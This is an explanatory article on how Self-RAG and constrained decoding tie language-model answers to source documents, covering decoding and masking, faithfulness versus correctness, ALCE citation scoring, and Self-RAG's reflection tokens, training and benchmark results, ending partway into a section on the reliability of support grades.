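# How Self-RAG and constrained decoding tie language-model output to a source

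## What it means for an answer to match its source

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. It learns many facts in training, but it writes false sentences as fluently as true ones. People who need a dependable answer therefore often give the model a source to answer from, such as a maintenance manual, a collection of court rulings or a database of facts. This helps, but the model can still write things that the source does not support.

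Researchers have built two main kinds of system to make a model's answers match a source. Self-RAG (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a model to judge its own sentences against passages from a document collection. Constrained decoding lets a model write only text or facts that the source contains. But "match" can mean at least four different things, and a system may achieve one of them while failing at the others.

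### From scores to words

Models work with tokens, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define as words or parts of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(ℓ(v)) / Σ exp(ℓ(w))

Here ℓ(v) is the score of token v, and the sum runs over all tokens w in the vocabulary. The same textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* applies the formula to the opening "So long and thanks for", using a toy vocabulary of four words. Scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 44, 33, 15 and 8 percent.

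Decoding turns such probabilities into text. It picks a token and appends it, the model computes new scores for the longer text, and the process repeats. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "that" would come up about once in twelve draws.

Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, does not always produce the most probable sequence. In an example from Dive into Deep Learning's *Beam Search*, a chapter of an online textbook, it produces a four-token sequence with a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.048. Taking the second most probable token at the second step leads to a more probable sequence, with 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.054. Beam search can find such sequences with little computation. It keeps the k most probable beginnings instead of one, extends each by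 every possible token, and again keeps the k most probable.

### Why passages do not bind the model

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds passages relevant to a question, a program puts the passages and the question into a prompt, and the model continues that prompt with an answer. Each answer token xᵢ then has the probability p(xᵢ | R(q), q, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), where q is the question, R(q) is the retrieved passages, and x₁ … xᵢ₋₁ are the earlier tokens of the answer.

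That probability depends only partly on the passages. Suppose a passage gives a pressure limit of 40 bar, and the model puts 90 percent on "40" and 4 percent on "60", a figure common in its training data. The model will then write "60" in about one of every 25 sampled answers, even though the correct passage is in the prompt. Jurafsky and Martin write that one can only "hope" an off-the-shelf model works out which passages are useful. In *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026) consider aircraft maintenance, where mechanics must follow approved manuals exactly. They conclude that RAG can make departures from the manual rarer but cannot rule them out as long as the model draws freely from its probabilities.

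A soft constraint is a score that makes source-consistent text more likely but forbids nothing. In the four-word example, adding 2 to the score of "that" raises its probability from 8 to 39 percent. "All" still has a probability of 29 percent, so the model may well generate it.

A hard constraint gives forbidden tokens zero probability, so that the model cannot write them. The usual tool is a mask, which changes the scores before the softmax:

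ℓ′(v) = ℓ(v) if v is in A, and ℓ′(v) = −∞ if it is not

A is the set of tokens that the rule allows at this point, and a program recomputes it at every step. Since exp(−∞) is zero, every token outside A gets zero probability, and the softmax divides all the probability among the tokens in A. If A holds only "the" and "that", their 33 and 8 percent become 80 and 20. For copying from a manual, A would contain only the tokens that come right after the copied words somewhere in the manual. For millions of facts, an index called a prefix tree can supply the set.

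*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that when a mask enforces a formal grammar, any completed output obeys that grammar. The proof does not cover the output's meaning. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026), which applies masks to computer programs, states that the guarantee concerns the decoding procedure and does not ensure that the text will end or that the program will behave correctly.

Masking also distorts the model's probabilities, because it checks each token without regard to where that token leads. Suppose two words may open a quotation, and the model gives the first 60 percent and the second 40. After the first, only 1 percent of the model's probability lies on continuations that the source contains; after the second, all of it does. Both words pass the mask, so sampling takes the first in 60 percent of cases and then forces the model to complete a quotation it had rated very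 unlikely. A procedure that weighed complete quotations by their probability would take the first word in about 1.5 percent of cases. *Attention Meets Reachability* makes the general point that masking is not the same as finding the model's most natural answer among the permitted ones.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) measures the pressure at each step by the feasible mass, the share of probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens before the mask removed the rest. In the example with "the" and "that", the feasible mass was 41 percent. In the paper's toy case, it stays below 53 percent throughout and is near zero for the early tokens. Every later token then depends on those unlikely early ones.

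### Four properties and one valve

Suppose a manual contains the sentence "The valve must not be opened above 40 bar," and a model cites the manual when answering a technician's question about the valve. Four conditions may or may not hold: the quoted or cited text exists in the source; it supports the claim, meaning it is sufficient evidence for it; the model relied on the text rather than answering from memory and adding the reference afterwards; and the claim is true.

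| Output | What the model writes | Cited text exists | Text supports claim | Model relied on it | Claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented quotation | "Close the valve at 35 bar." | no | no | no | unknown |
| Clipped quotation | The valve may "be opened above 40 bar." | yes | no | not visible | no |
| Correct paraphrase | Do not open the valve when the pressure exceeds 40 bar. | yes, in other words | yes | not visible | yes |
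| Misattached quotation | Above 40 bar the seal fails: "The valve must not be opened above 40 bar." | yes | no | not visible | unknown |
| Outdated quotation | The limit is 40 bar: "The valve must not be opened above 40 bar." | yes | yes | not visible | no |

The clipped quotation is probably the most dangerous of the five, because it copies five consecutive words from the manual but turns a prohibition into a permission. A mask that admits only verbatim spans, which are continuous stretches copied exactly from the source, would allow it. The same mask would block the paraphrase, even though the paraphrase breaks none of the four properties. The problem with the misattached quotation is its claim about the seal. The manual gives a limit but no reason for it, so the claim may be right or wrong, but the manual's sentence is not evidence for it. As for the outdated quotation, suppose that a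 newer edition has lowered the limit to 25 bar. The quotation is still copied exactly and the old edition fully supports the claim, but a technician who acts on it opens the valve at a dangerous pressure.

That last case shows the difference between faithfulness to the source and factual correctness. An output is faithful when the source supports everything in it, whether or not the source is right, and factually correct when it is true of the world. An output can also be true but unfaithful. The survey *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that summarizes an article about vaccines and adds that China has already begun clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. The article doesn't say this, so the summary is unfaithful, although the statement is true. The survey also cites work in which more than half of the people, places and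 other entities that models added to summaries without support were factual.

### What a program can check

A program can check whether a quotation appears in a source by comparing the text character by character. The comparison itself can't be wrong, though the program may be using the wrong document, such as last year's manual. But matching characters doesn't show whether the source supports an answer. The paraphrase would fail this check despite having the same meaning as the manual's sentence, and the clipped quotation would pass despite having the opposite meaning. Checking support requires judging meaning, which in practice is done by a language model or an entailment model, a classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another. Both make mistakes. Self-RAG also uses a trained model to judge whether a passage fully supports, partially supports or does not support a sentence,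 so its verdict can be wrong too.

The text of an answer does not show whether the model relied on its source. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. A model that learned the capital of Germany in training can write "Berlin", then find and cite a passage that agrees, and the result is word for word what it would have written had it used the passage. The paper calls this post-rationalization. It counts a citation as faithful only if the model received the cited document, and the document both supports the statement and causally affected it. This "citation faithfulness" is stricter than faithfulness to the source. In the paper's experiment, up to 57 percent of citations failed the test. This probably matters even when the passage supports the claim, because a model that writes from memory and then looks for a match will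 go on writing "40 bar" after the manual has changed.

Testing whether a model relies on a source requires changing its input. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer a question from five passages, copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited, and ran the model again. In one example, the model was asked who plays the Joker in a Batman film, and it correctly named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added the four words to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

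The citation moved to the doctored passage for 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 percent of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 2.9 percent on a set based on web text. Khan and Bhuyan summarize the Wikipedia results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven. But the experiment measures how often planting four words in a passage moves a citation to it, which is not quite the same as how often citations are unfaithful without such tampering. It does show that matching words are sometimes enough to attract a citation.

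### How ALCE scores citations

Most of the research measures support, and much of it uses the definitions from a benchmark called ALCE. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, which is built from three collections of questions. A system must answer each question and cite 100-word passages for every statement (usually a sentence). An entailment model called TRUE then checks the citations. The result, φ(P, s), is 1 if TRUE classifies the passages P as entailing the statement s, and 0 if not.

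Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. A statement scores 1 if it has at least one citation and its cited passages, joined together, entail it (φ = 1). Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute support. A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not "irrelevant". A citation is irrelevant if it does not entail the statement alone and the statement's other citations together do.

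Suppose passage A is the valve sentence, passage B notes that the valve is red, and passage C explains that gauge 2 shows the pressure at the valve. A model writes three statements:

- "Do not open the valve above 40 bar", citing A and B. A suffices, so recall is 1. A scores 1 for precision, and B scores 0 because it adds nothing.
- "Above 40 bar the seal fails", citing A. Recall is 0, and the citation scores 0 as well.
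- "Do not open the valve when gauge 2 reads more than 40 bar", citing A and C. Neither passage entails this alone, but together they do, and removing either one breaks the support. Recall is 1 and both citations score 1.

Recall is then 2 out of 3, or 67 percent, and precision is 3 out of 5, or 60 percent.

The precision rule is too strict with citations that support only part of a sentence. If one passage supports a whole sentence and a second supports half of it, the second counts as irrelevant. *ALiiCE* (2024) gives an example in which ALCE rejects a reasonable citation for this reason. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the problem. In their tests, automatic judgements matched human ones 85.1 percent of the time for recall but only 77.6 percent for precision.

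An answer can have high citation scores and still be poor. A system that returns the top passage from the search and cites it gets almost perfect citation scores, so ALCE also scores fluency and correctness. On ELI5, the benchmark's collection of "how" and "why" questions from Reddit, the 2023 version of ChatGPT scored higher on correctness but lower on support when it answered without passages. With five passages in the prompt, its answers covered 12.0 percent of the reference claims, with a citation recall of 51.1 percent. Without passages, and with citations added afterwards by a search for the best-matching text, they covered 18.6 percent of the claims, with a citation recall of 15.5 percent.

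## How Self-RAG learns to retrieve and to judge its own sentences

An ordinary RAG system fetches a fixed number of passages for every request, even a request for a poem, and does not check the finished answer against them. Asai and colleagues introduced Self-RAG in October 2023 to change both behaviors. Before each sentence, a Self-RAG model predicts whether a passage would help. If so, a search system fetches several passages and the model writes one possible sentence from each. The model then grades these sentences, and a program uses the grades to pick the best one.

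In Self-RAG, a single model both writes the text and grades it. Asai and colleagues added a few special "reflection tokens" to the model's vocabulary and trained it to write them between its sentences. The model predicts a reflection token the same way it predicts a word, and a program reads the token's probability and acts on it. Other researchers in 2023 were adding separate models to RAG, such as an entailment model that filters out unhelpful passages.

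### The four kinds of reflection token

| Token | What the model predicts | What the prediction is based on | Possible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | whether the next sentence needs a passage | the request and any answer so far | yes, no, continue |
| IsRel | whether a passage is useful for the request | the request and the passage | relevant, irrelevant |
| IsSup | how far the passage supports the sentence | the request, the passage and the sentence | fully supported, partially supported, no support |
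| IsUse | how useful the answer is | the request and the answer | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 (5 is best) |

"Continue" means the model can write another sentence from the passage it already has. "No support" also covers contradiction, so a sentence that the passage refutes gets the same grade as one about something the passage never mentions. Retrieve, IsRel and IsSup apply to one sentence at a time, and IsUse applies to the whole answer.

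None of the four tokens measures whether a statement is true. IsSup only compares a sentence with a passage. IsUse rates what the paper calls perceived utility, or how helpful and informative an answer looks, whether or not it is factual. An answer that accurately repeats an outdated manual could therefore get the top grade on all three grading tokens.

### Labels from GPT-4 and a critic to copy them

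Training needed texts with reflection tokens already in the right places. No such texts existed, and paying people to grade every sentence would have been expensive, so Asai and colleagues had GPT-4, a large OpenAI model, produce a first set of labels. For each kind of token, they wrote an instruction with one or more worked examples, and they threw out responses in the wrong format. This left 12,594 labels for Retrieve, 19,317 for IsRel, 11,181 for IsSup and 3,831 for IsUse.

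These instructions define what the tokens mean in practice. In the Retrieve examples, a request for the capital of France gets a "yes" because documents can help even with a widely known fact. Computing the area of a circle and writing a short story each get a "no". In an IsRel example, a passage on the minimum age for US senators is labeled irrelevant to a question about the minimum age for the House of Representatives. In an IsUse example, the question is who the British prime minister is as of 2023, and the response is that Boris Johnson held the post from 2019 to 2022. The response is true but gets only a 2 because it doesn't answer the question.

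The instruction for IsSup is less consistent. It reserves "fully supported" for sentences "almost identical" to part of the evidence, but the worked example that follows is more lenient. The example gives that grade to a sentence that lists text classification and recognizing synonyms among the uses of word embeddings (representations of words as lists of numbers), although the evidence mentions neither use. All of Self-RAG's later support grades derive from the labels GPT-4 produced with this instruction, so some of the leniency may have carried over.

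Labelling the whole training set with GPT-4 would have been costly, and other researchers could not have reproduced the work without paying for the same model. Asai and colleagues therefore trained a critic, a smaller model that imitates GPT-4's labels. They started from Llama 2 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters whose weights Meta had released, and trained it to maximize

log p(r | x, y)

where x is the request, y is the answer or sentence, and r is GPT-4's label. For IsRel and IsSup, the critic also needs the passage. The critic learned to reproduce most of GPT-4's labels, though it did better on some kinds of token than on others.

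### Inserting the tokens and training the generator

Asai and colleagues then used the critic to add reflection tokens to 145,619 existing request-answer pairs. About 92,000 pairs came from general instruction collections, with tasks such as writing a poem or explaining a concept. The other 54,000 or so came from collections that require factual knowledge, such as FEVER, a set of claims to verify.

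For each pair, the critic first predicted whether retrieval would help with the answer. If not, it only added a usefulness grade. If so, a search system looked for passages, using the request and the complete answer as its query, and a program split the answer into sentences. The critic then went through the sentences in order. If a sentence needed no passage, the critic inserted a "no". If it needed one, the critic graded each retrieved passage for relevance and support, and a program inserted one passage before the sentence. The program chose the highest-ranked search result among the relevant passages that at least partially supported the sentence. If no passage qualified, it inserted a random retrieved passage with the critic's poor grade.

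Those poor passages were probably useful in training, because a model can learn from them that a search sometimes returns nothing of use and that it can write the next sentence anyway. One of the paper's training examples is about a manager who has to delegate tasks for an event. In it, a passage about software-design workshops comes before a sentence about a graphic designer who makes the invitations, and the critic has marked the passage as irrelevant.

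This data matches the finished model's use in the order of the tokens but not in the search, though Asai and colleagues write that it "precisely mimics" that use. In the training data, the answer already existed, so the search system could use it to find matching passages. In use, the search system has only the request and the previous sentence, so the passages it finds will tend to fit the next sentence less well.

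The last step was to train the generator, the model that answers requests. Asai and colleagues made two versions, from Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In next-token prediction, training adjusts the network so that it gives each token of a text a higher probability, given the tokens before it. If z₁ … zₙ are the tokens of the answer with its passages and reflection tokens, training reduces a quantity called the loss:

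L = − Σ mᵢ log p(zᵢ | x, z₁ … zᵢ₋₁)

Here mᵢ is 0 for tokens inside a retrieved passage and 1 for all others. Suppose the training text contains "yes" for Retrieve, then the manual's sentence "The valve must not be opened above 40 bar", then "relevant", "Keep the valve closed above 40 bar", "fully supported" and a rating of 5. The generator learns to predict everything except the manual's sentence, because a search system will supply the passages. It still reads that sentence as context, so it can learn how an answer depends on a passage.

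This is much simpler than reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which a separate reward model scores the quality of the model's new outputs throughout training. Self-RAG uses the critic only before the generator's training begins. The generator learns to write the grades itself, so the critic isn't needed afterward.

### Whether to retrieve

When someone sends a request to the finished model, the first thing the program looks at is the Retrieve token. It could simply fetch passages whenever the model writes "yes". By default, it instead compares two probabilities and fetches passages if

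p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)) > δ

The threshold δ is 0.2 for most of the paper's tests, so the program retrieves unless "no" is at least four times as probable as "yes". If the model gives "yes" a probability of 15 percent and "no" 45 percent, "yes" has 0.25 of their combined probability, and the program retrieves even though "no" is more probable. Lowering δ makes retrieval more frequent. Asai and colleagues set it to 0 for questions from ALCE, the benchmark that scores citations, so that the program always retrieves. Someone who wants help with a personal essay might prefer a high threshold.

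One possible objection to this training is that the Retrieve labels were assigned without testing what the generator had already learned. GPT-4 and a critic assigned them by judging whether a request looked like one that documents could help with. Islam, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Open-RAG*, a later system built on Self-RAG, argue that models have learned different things, so one model may not reliably predict when another needs retrieval. They instead make the model answer without passages first, measure its confidence in that answer, and retrieve only if the confidence is below a threshold.

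They test two measures of confidence: the lowest token probability in the answer and the geometric mean of all its token probabilities. For a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the lowest is 0.3 and the geometric mean is 0.62, so with a threshold of 0.5 only the first measure would trigger retrieval. Neither measure triggers retrieval when the model gives every token of a wrong answer a high probability.

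### One candidate sentence per passage

If the program retrieves, it searches with the request and the most recent sentence. The default search system, Contriever, returns the five best-matching passages from Wikipedia, and some of the paper's tests add five more from a web search. The full method allows a new search before every sentence, but short answers usually need only one. For the long-form tests, the code Asai and colleagues released also works from passages retrieved in advance.

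The program then runs the model on all the passages in parallel. The input to each run is the request, the answer so far and one passage. The model grades the passage's relevance, writes a sentence, and grades the sentence for support and usefulness. (The published algorithm has a usefulness grade for every candidate sentence, although the training data contains one only at the end of each answer.) The model uses greedy decoding within a sentence, so five passages produce five candidates, and differences between the candidates come only from the passages.

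### The segment score

To choose among the candidates, the program adds up four numbers for each:

score = p(sentence) + w_rel · s_rel + w_sup · s_sup + w_use · s_use

Self-RAG scores each sentence using the probability that the model gave it and weighted scores for relevance, support and usefulness. The default weights are 1.0 for relevance, 1.0 for support and 0.5 for usefulness.

The three token scores come from the probabilities of the possible grades:

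- s_rel = p(relevant) / (p(relevant) + p(irrelevant))
- s_sup = (p(fully) + 0.5 · p(partially)) / (p(fully) + p(partially) + p(no support))
- s_use = (p(5) + 0.5 · p(4) − 0.5 · p(2) − p(1)) / (p(5) + p(4) + p(3) + p(2) + p(1))

Because the score uses the probabilities of the grades, a sentence for which "fully supported" has a probability of 95 percent scores higher than one for which it has 51 percent, though the model would write the same grade for both. Partial support counts half as much as full support. Relevance and support range from 0 to 1. Usefulness ranges from −1 to 1, but its weight is 0.5, so it can change the total by at most half a point in either direction.

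Suppose a technician asks why the valve from the earlier examples must stay closed above 40 bar. The search finds the manual's sentence, which gives the limit without a reason, and a maintenance bulletin which notes that the spindle may jam at higher pressures. The model writes candidate A from the manual and candidate B from the bulletin:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | "Above 40 bar the seal fails." | "Above 40 bar the spindle can jam." |
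| Sentence probability | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Relevance score | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Support score | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Usefulness score | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Total with default weights | 2.15 | 2.40 |
| Total with a support weight of 0 | 1.75 | 1.55 |

The model assigns A a higher probability, perhaps because failing seals are common in its training data. A's total is 0.50 + 0.95 + 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 2.15. B's is 0.35 + 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 2.40, so B wins. If the support weight is zero, A wins by 1.75 to 1.55, and the ranking changes at a weight of about 0.44. Users can change the weights for each task without retraining the model, which is one of the method's main advantages.

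The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks as the sentence grows. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a sentence probability of only 0.12. Applied literally, the formula therefore gives a sum that depends almost entirely on the grades for long sentences, while the model's preference for a wording still matters for very short ones. Using the geometric mean of the token probabilities would avoid this, since in this example it would be 0.9 at any length.

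### Searching over sentences

The best candidate in one round may not lead to the best answer, so the program keeps more than one, as in beam search but with whole sentences in place of tokens. By default, it keeps the two highest-scoring candidates, has the model continue each from every passage, scores the new sentences, and again keeps two. It stops after at most six rounds and returns the better answer. With five passages per round, there are five candidates in the first round and ten in each later one, so a six-sentence answer can require the model to write 55 sentences.

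In the valve example, both A and B would survive the first round. The final answer could still begin with A, the unsupported claim about the seal, if the model then generated a sentence that the passages supported well after A but none that they supported after B.

For multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, the program instead pools the scores of all candidates that give the same answer and picks the answer with the highest pooled score. Several passages that each moderately support "true" can therefore outweigh a single passage that strongly supports "false".

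### Discarding unsupported sentences

The segment score is only a soft constraint. If the model had given candidate A a probability of 0.80 instead of 0.50, A would have beaten B by 2.45 to 2.40 despite its poor support. Asai and colleagues therefore describe a stricter option, in which the program discards any candidate the model grades "no support", whatever its other scores. Suppose A's support score of 0.40 came from probabilities of 25 percent for "fully supported", 30 percent for "partially supported" and 45 percent for "no support". The model would write "no support", because that is the most probable grade, and the program would discard A.

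The paper calls this a hard constraint. The model writes without restriction, and the program then removes every sentence with that grade, whereas a mask restricts the model as it writes. If all the candidates get that grade, the program needs a fallback, such as declining to answer.

However, the grade is still the model's own prediction, so the strict rule catches an unsupported sentence only if the model grades it correctly. Two of the paper's examples show this. In one, the model wrote that the businessman Rory Tapner has run the bank Coutts since 2010, although he stepped down in 2015 according to the passage it used. The model correctly graded the sentence as contradictory, so the strict rule would have caught the mistake. In the other, someone asked who wrote *The Lie*. The search returned a passage about *Lying*, a book by Sam Harris, and the model named Harris as the author of *The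 Lie*. It graded the passage relevant, the sentence fully supported and the answer a 5, so the strict rule would have let the mistake through.

This kind of failure is hard to avoid when one network both writes and grades the sentences. A model that confuses two titles when it writes a sentence is likely to confuse them again when it grades it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of RAG systems that plan their own searches, lists blind spots and over-confidence as the main limitations of methods that rely on self-criticism.

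Even if every grade were correct, some unsupported text would remain, because the option as described removes only sentences graded "no support". Under the instruction given to GPT-4, a "partially supported" sentence can contain major information that the evidence does not discuss. A user who wants every detail supported would have to discard these sentences too, including many useful ones.

Other sentences never get a support grade. When the model predicts that it needs no passage, it has nothing to compare the sentence with, so it grades only usefulness. A threshold of 0 prevents this by forcing retrieval. The "continue" token can also leave sentences without a support grade. In the paper's example, a short biography of the film director Sergei Bodrov, the passage fully supported the model's first sentence. The model then continued from the same passage with two more sentences, which gave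 a birthplace and the presidency of a film producers' guild. The passage mentions neither fact, but the printed output shows no support grade for either sentence, so a rule that discards sentences with bad grades would not remove them.

### One passage at a time

Because the model writes each candidate from a single passage, it can't easily combine information from several. To write the earlier advice "Do not open the valve when gauge 2 reads more than 40 bar", it needs both the passage with the limit and the passage about the gauge, but each run includes only one of them. Since every run also includes the answer so far, the model could state the two facts in separate, fully supported sentences and then draw the conclusion in a third. But it would have to grade the third sentence against one passage, and neither passage fully supports it, so the scoring would favour a list of separate facts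 over the conclusion that the technician needs.

One way to handle such questions is to split them into smaller ones and retrieve passages for each. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) points out that without a check on each step, errors accumulate until the final answer is wrong. Islam and colleagues instead built Open-RAG, which keeps Self-RAG's four kinds of token and default weights but writes each candidate from a set of passages rather than a single one. To train the model to do this, they made 28,000 additional examples from questions that require two passages.

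In these examples, a set of passages is labelled relevant if at least one of them is relevant. The answer is labelled fully supported if every passage in the set passes a check on its own, and partially supported otherwise. This avoids the difficult judgement of whether two passages together prove a statement, but the support label then depends only on the passages, without comparing them to what the answer claims.

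*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) moves further from the original design. It answers questions about scientific literature from a collection of 45 million papers. Such questions usually require several papers, so the model receives all the top passages together and writes a complete draft with citations. It then writes up to three sentences of feedback on the draft instead of assigning fixed grades. For example, it might note that the answer covers only one type of task and should include others. If something is missing, the model also writes a new search query. It revises the draft for each piece of feedback in turn.

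Written feedback can describe problems that Self-RAG has no token for, such as poor organization or a missing topic. But it doesn't give each sentence a probability that a program can weight or compare with a cutoff. In its final step, OpenScholar also has the model check its citations and add missing ones, which makes post-rationalization possible.

Many newer systems also do without Self-RAG's special training. *RAGSmith* (2025) describes "agentic RAG", in which developers prompt a general-purpose model to search when it is unsure, rewrite its queries, and verify its answer against what it found. This structure is close to Self-RAG's but much easier to set up, since it works with any capable model. However, according to *SoK*, a model may keep rewriting its query indefinitely while the search returns the same unhelpful documents. Self-RAG avoids this because it runs a fixed number of rounds.

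## What Self-RAG gained, what it costs and how reliable its judgements are

Asai and colleagues tested Self-RAG on six tasks in 2023, and by far the largest gain was in citations. On one set of questions, Self-RAG's sentences had supporting citations nearly as often as those of ChatGPT with retrieval, while sentences from ordinary RAG systems of Self-RAG's size rarely had them. But Self-RAG's answers to those questions were no more correct than those of the ordinary systems.

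### The six tasks

Two of the tasks have a fixed set of possible answers. In PubHealth, the model judges whether a claim about public health is true, and ARC-Challenge consists of multiple-choice questions from science exams. Two others, PopQA and TriviaQA, require short factual answers. The team used 1,399 PopQA questions about obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 100 views a month, and 11,313 general questions from TriviaQA. An answer to either counts as correct if it contains the reference answer.

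The last two tasks require longer answers. In one, the model writes short biographies, and FactScore estimates the share of their individual facts that are accurate. The other is ASQA, a part of the ALCE benchmark with ambiguous questions that can have several correct answers.

Asai and colleagues compared Self-RAG with other models that received passages from the same search system, including ChatGPT and Alpaca, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. The most informative comparison is with Llama2-FT, which was trained on the same requests and answers as Self-RAG but without passages or reflection tokens, and received passages only during the tests. Any difference between its results and Self-RAG 7B's must therefore come from Self-RAG's method, not its training answers.

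| Test | Alpaca 13B with passages | Llama2-FT 7B with passages | Self-RAG 7B | Self-RAG 13B | ChatGPT with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 46.1 | 48.7 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 50.8 |
| TriviaQA | 66.9 | 57.3 | 66.4 | 69.3 | 65.7 |
| PubHealth | 51.1 | 64.3 | 72.4 | 74.5 | 54.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 57.6 | 65.8 | 67.3 | 73.1 | 75.3 |
| Biographies (FactScore) | 77.7 | 78.2 | 81.2 | 80.2 | not reported |
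| ASQA, correctness | 34.8 | 31.0 | 30.0 | 31.7 | 40.7 |
| ASQA, fluency | 56.6 | 51.2 | 74.3 | 71.6 | 79.7 |
| ASQA, citation precision | 2.0 | 5.0 | 66.9 | 70.3 | 65.1 |
| ASQA, citation recall | 3.8 | 7.5 | 67.8 | 71.3 | 76.6 |

Self-RAG 7B beat Llama2-FT by 6 to 9 points on PopQA, TriviaQA and PubHealth, but by only 1.5 on ARC-Challenge and 3 on biographies. Most of the improvement on biographies came from retrieving passages. Plain Llama 2 7B scored 44.5 without them and 78.0 with them, and Self-RAG added about 3 points more.

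Self-RAG's lead over ChatGPT is less impressive than it looks, because retrieved passages made ChatGPT worse on some tasks, lowering its score from 74.3 to 65.7 on TriviaQA and from 70.1 to 54.7 on PubHealth. Without passages, ChatGPT did better than both Self-RAG models on TriviaQA and ARC-Challenge, although the paper's abstract reports that Self-RAG outperformed ChatGPT on question answering and reasoning in general. All these models are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing methods.

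### Better citations without more correct answers

On ASQA, correctness is the share of a question's reference answers that appear in the output. Self-RAG 7B scored 30.0 and Llama2-FT 31.0, so the method did not improve correctness. Self-RAG's citation precision was 66.9, compared with 5.0 for Llama2-FT, and its citation recall was 67.8, compared with 7.5. Alpaca 13B had the highest correctness of the openly available models, at 34.8, but one of the lowest citation scores. Asai and colleagues' claim that Self-RAG did best among such models on all tasks is therefore wrong for correctness on ASQA.

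A system can score well on citations and poorly on correctness, or the reverse. Suppose a manual covers three versions of a valve, with limits of 25, 40 and 60 bar, and a technician asks for the limit without naming a version. One system answers "The standard version has a limit of 40 bar" and cites the right passage. It gets full marks for citation precision and recall but a third of the marks for correctness. Another system lists all three limits without citing anything, so it gets full marks for correctness and zero for citation recall. The technician could check the first answer in a minute, but it would give the wrong limit if they had one of the other two valves.

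Longer answers can also score higher on correctness because they have more chances to contain a reference answer. Asai and colleagues capped outputs at 100 tokens because the chat version of Llama 2 was gaining points this way. They say the smaller Self-RAG model sometimes beats the 13B model on factual precision, as it did on biographies, because it often writes short, closely grounded text.

Part of the citation gap probably comes from how the systems produce citations. The team told the baseline models to put bracketed passage numbers in their answers, which small models may do badly or not at all. Self-RAG avoids this problem because it writes each sentence from one passage, which a program can attach as the citation. ALCE gives uncited sentences a recall of zero, so Alpaca's recall of 3.8 percent doesn't mean that the passages failed to support the other 96 percent of its sentences.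 A missing citation is still a defect for a reader who wants to check an answer.

Self-RAG also had an advantage over Alpaca because its training data contained 3,897 ASQA examples. Llama2-FT was trained on the same examples but scored only 5.0 for citation precision, so familiarity with the questions can't explain Self-RAG's gain in citations.

Asai and colleagues also checked whether the models' correct answers to PopQA and TriviaQA questions appeared in the retrieved passages. Only 2 percent of Self-RAG 7B's correct answers were missing from the passages, against 15 to 20 percent for the Alpaca models and the chat version of Llama 2. This suggests that Self-RAG keeps closer to its passages, but it doesn't prove that the model relied on them, since post-rationalized answers would also appear there. Keeping to the passages may also be a disadvantage when the search fails, because the model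 would miss correct answers that the other models can give without support from a passage.

### Which parts of the method matter

Asai and colleagues removed parts of Self-RAG one at a time (ablation) to find out which ones produce the gains. To save time, they trained these versions on 50,000 examples instead of about 146,000, and used only 150 ASQA questions.

Two of the versions were trained differently, one on requests and answers alone and the other with the top search result always included but no reflection tokens. Both did much worse than Self-RAG across the tasks, so the model seems to need training with both passages and reflection tokens.

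Other changes affected only the finished model. Using just the top search result, as a simple RAG system might, caused a large drop in performance on PopQA and ASQA. Removing the support score from the ranking of candidate sentences also lowered the ASQA result. The support grade therefore helps when the model answers, beyond whatever the model gained by learning to write it.

One variant, called "hard constraints", changes only the rule for when to search. It retrieves whenever the model writes "yes", without using the threshold. None of the six variants tests the strict option of discarding every sentence graded "no support", so the ablations don't show how many unsupported sentences this would catch or how many good ones it would throw away.

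Asai and colleagues also varied the weight of the support score on ASQA. A higher weight improved citation precision but lowered fluency, measured with MAUVE, which scores how closely a collection of outputs resembles human writing. They explain that longer and more fluent text tends to contain more claims that the citations don't fully support. A high weight makes the program more likely to choose sentences that stay close to a passage, and together these can read like a list of extracts. In a maintenance manual, the extra precision is probably worth the loss of fluency.

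The team also trained versions on 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000 examples and compared them with the full model. Scores mostly rose with more data, especially on PopQA and in ASQA's citation precision. Llama2-FT improved little between 50,000 and 150,000 examples, which suggests that the grades and passages take longer to learn than the answers.

### How reliable the support grade is

The generator learned its support grades from GPT-4 by way of the critic, and each step can add mistakes.

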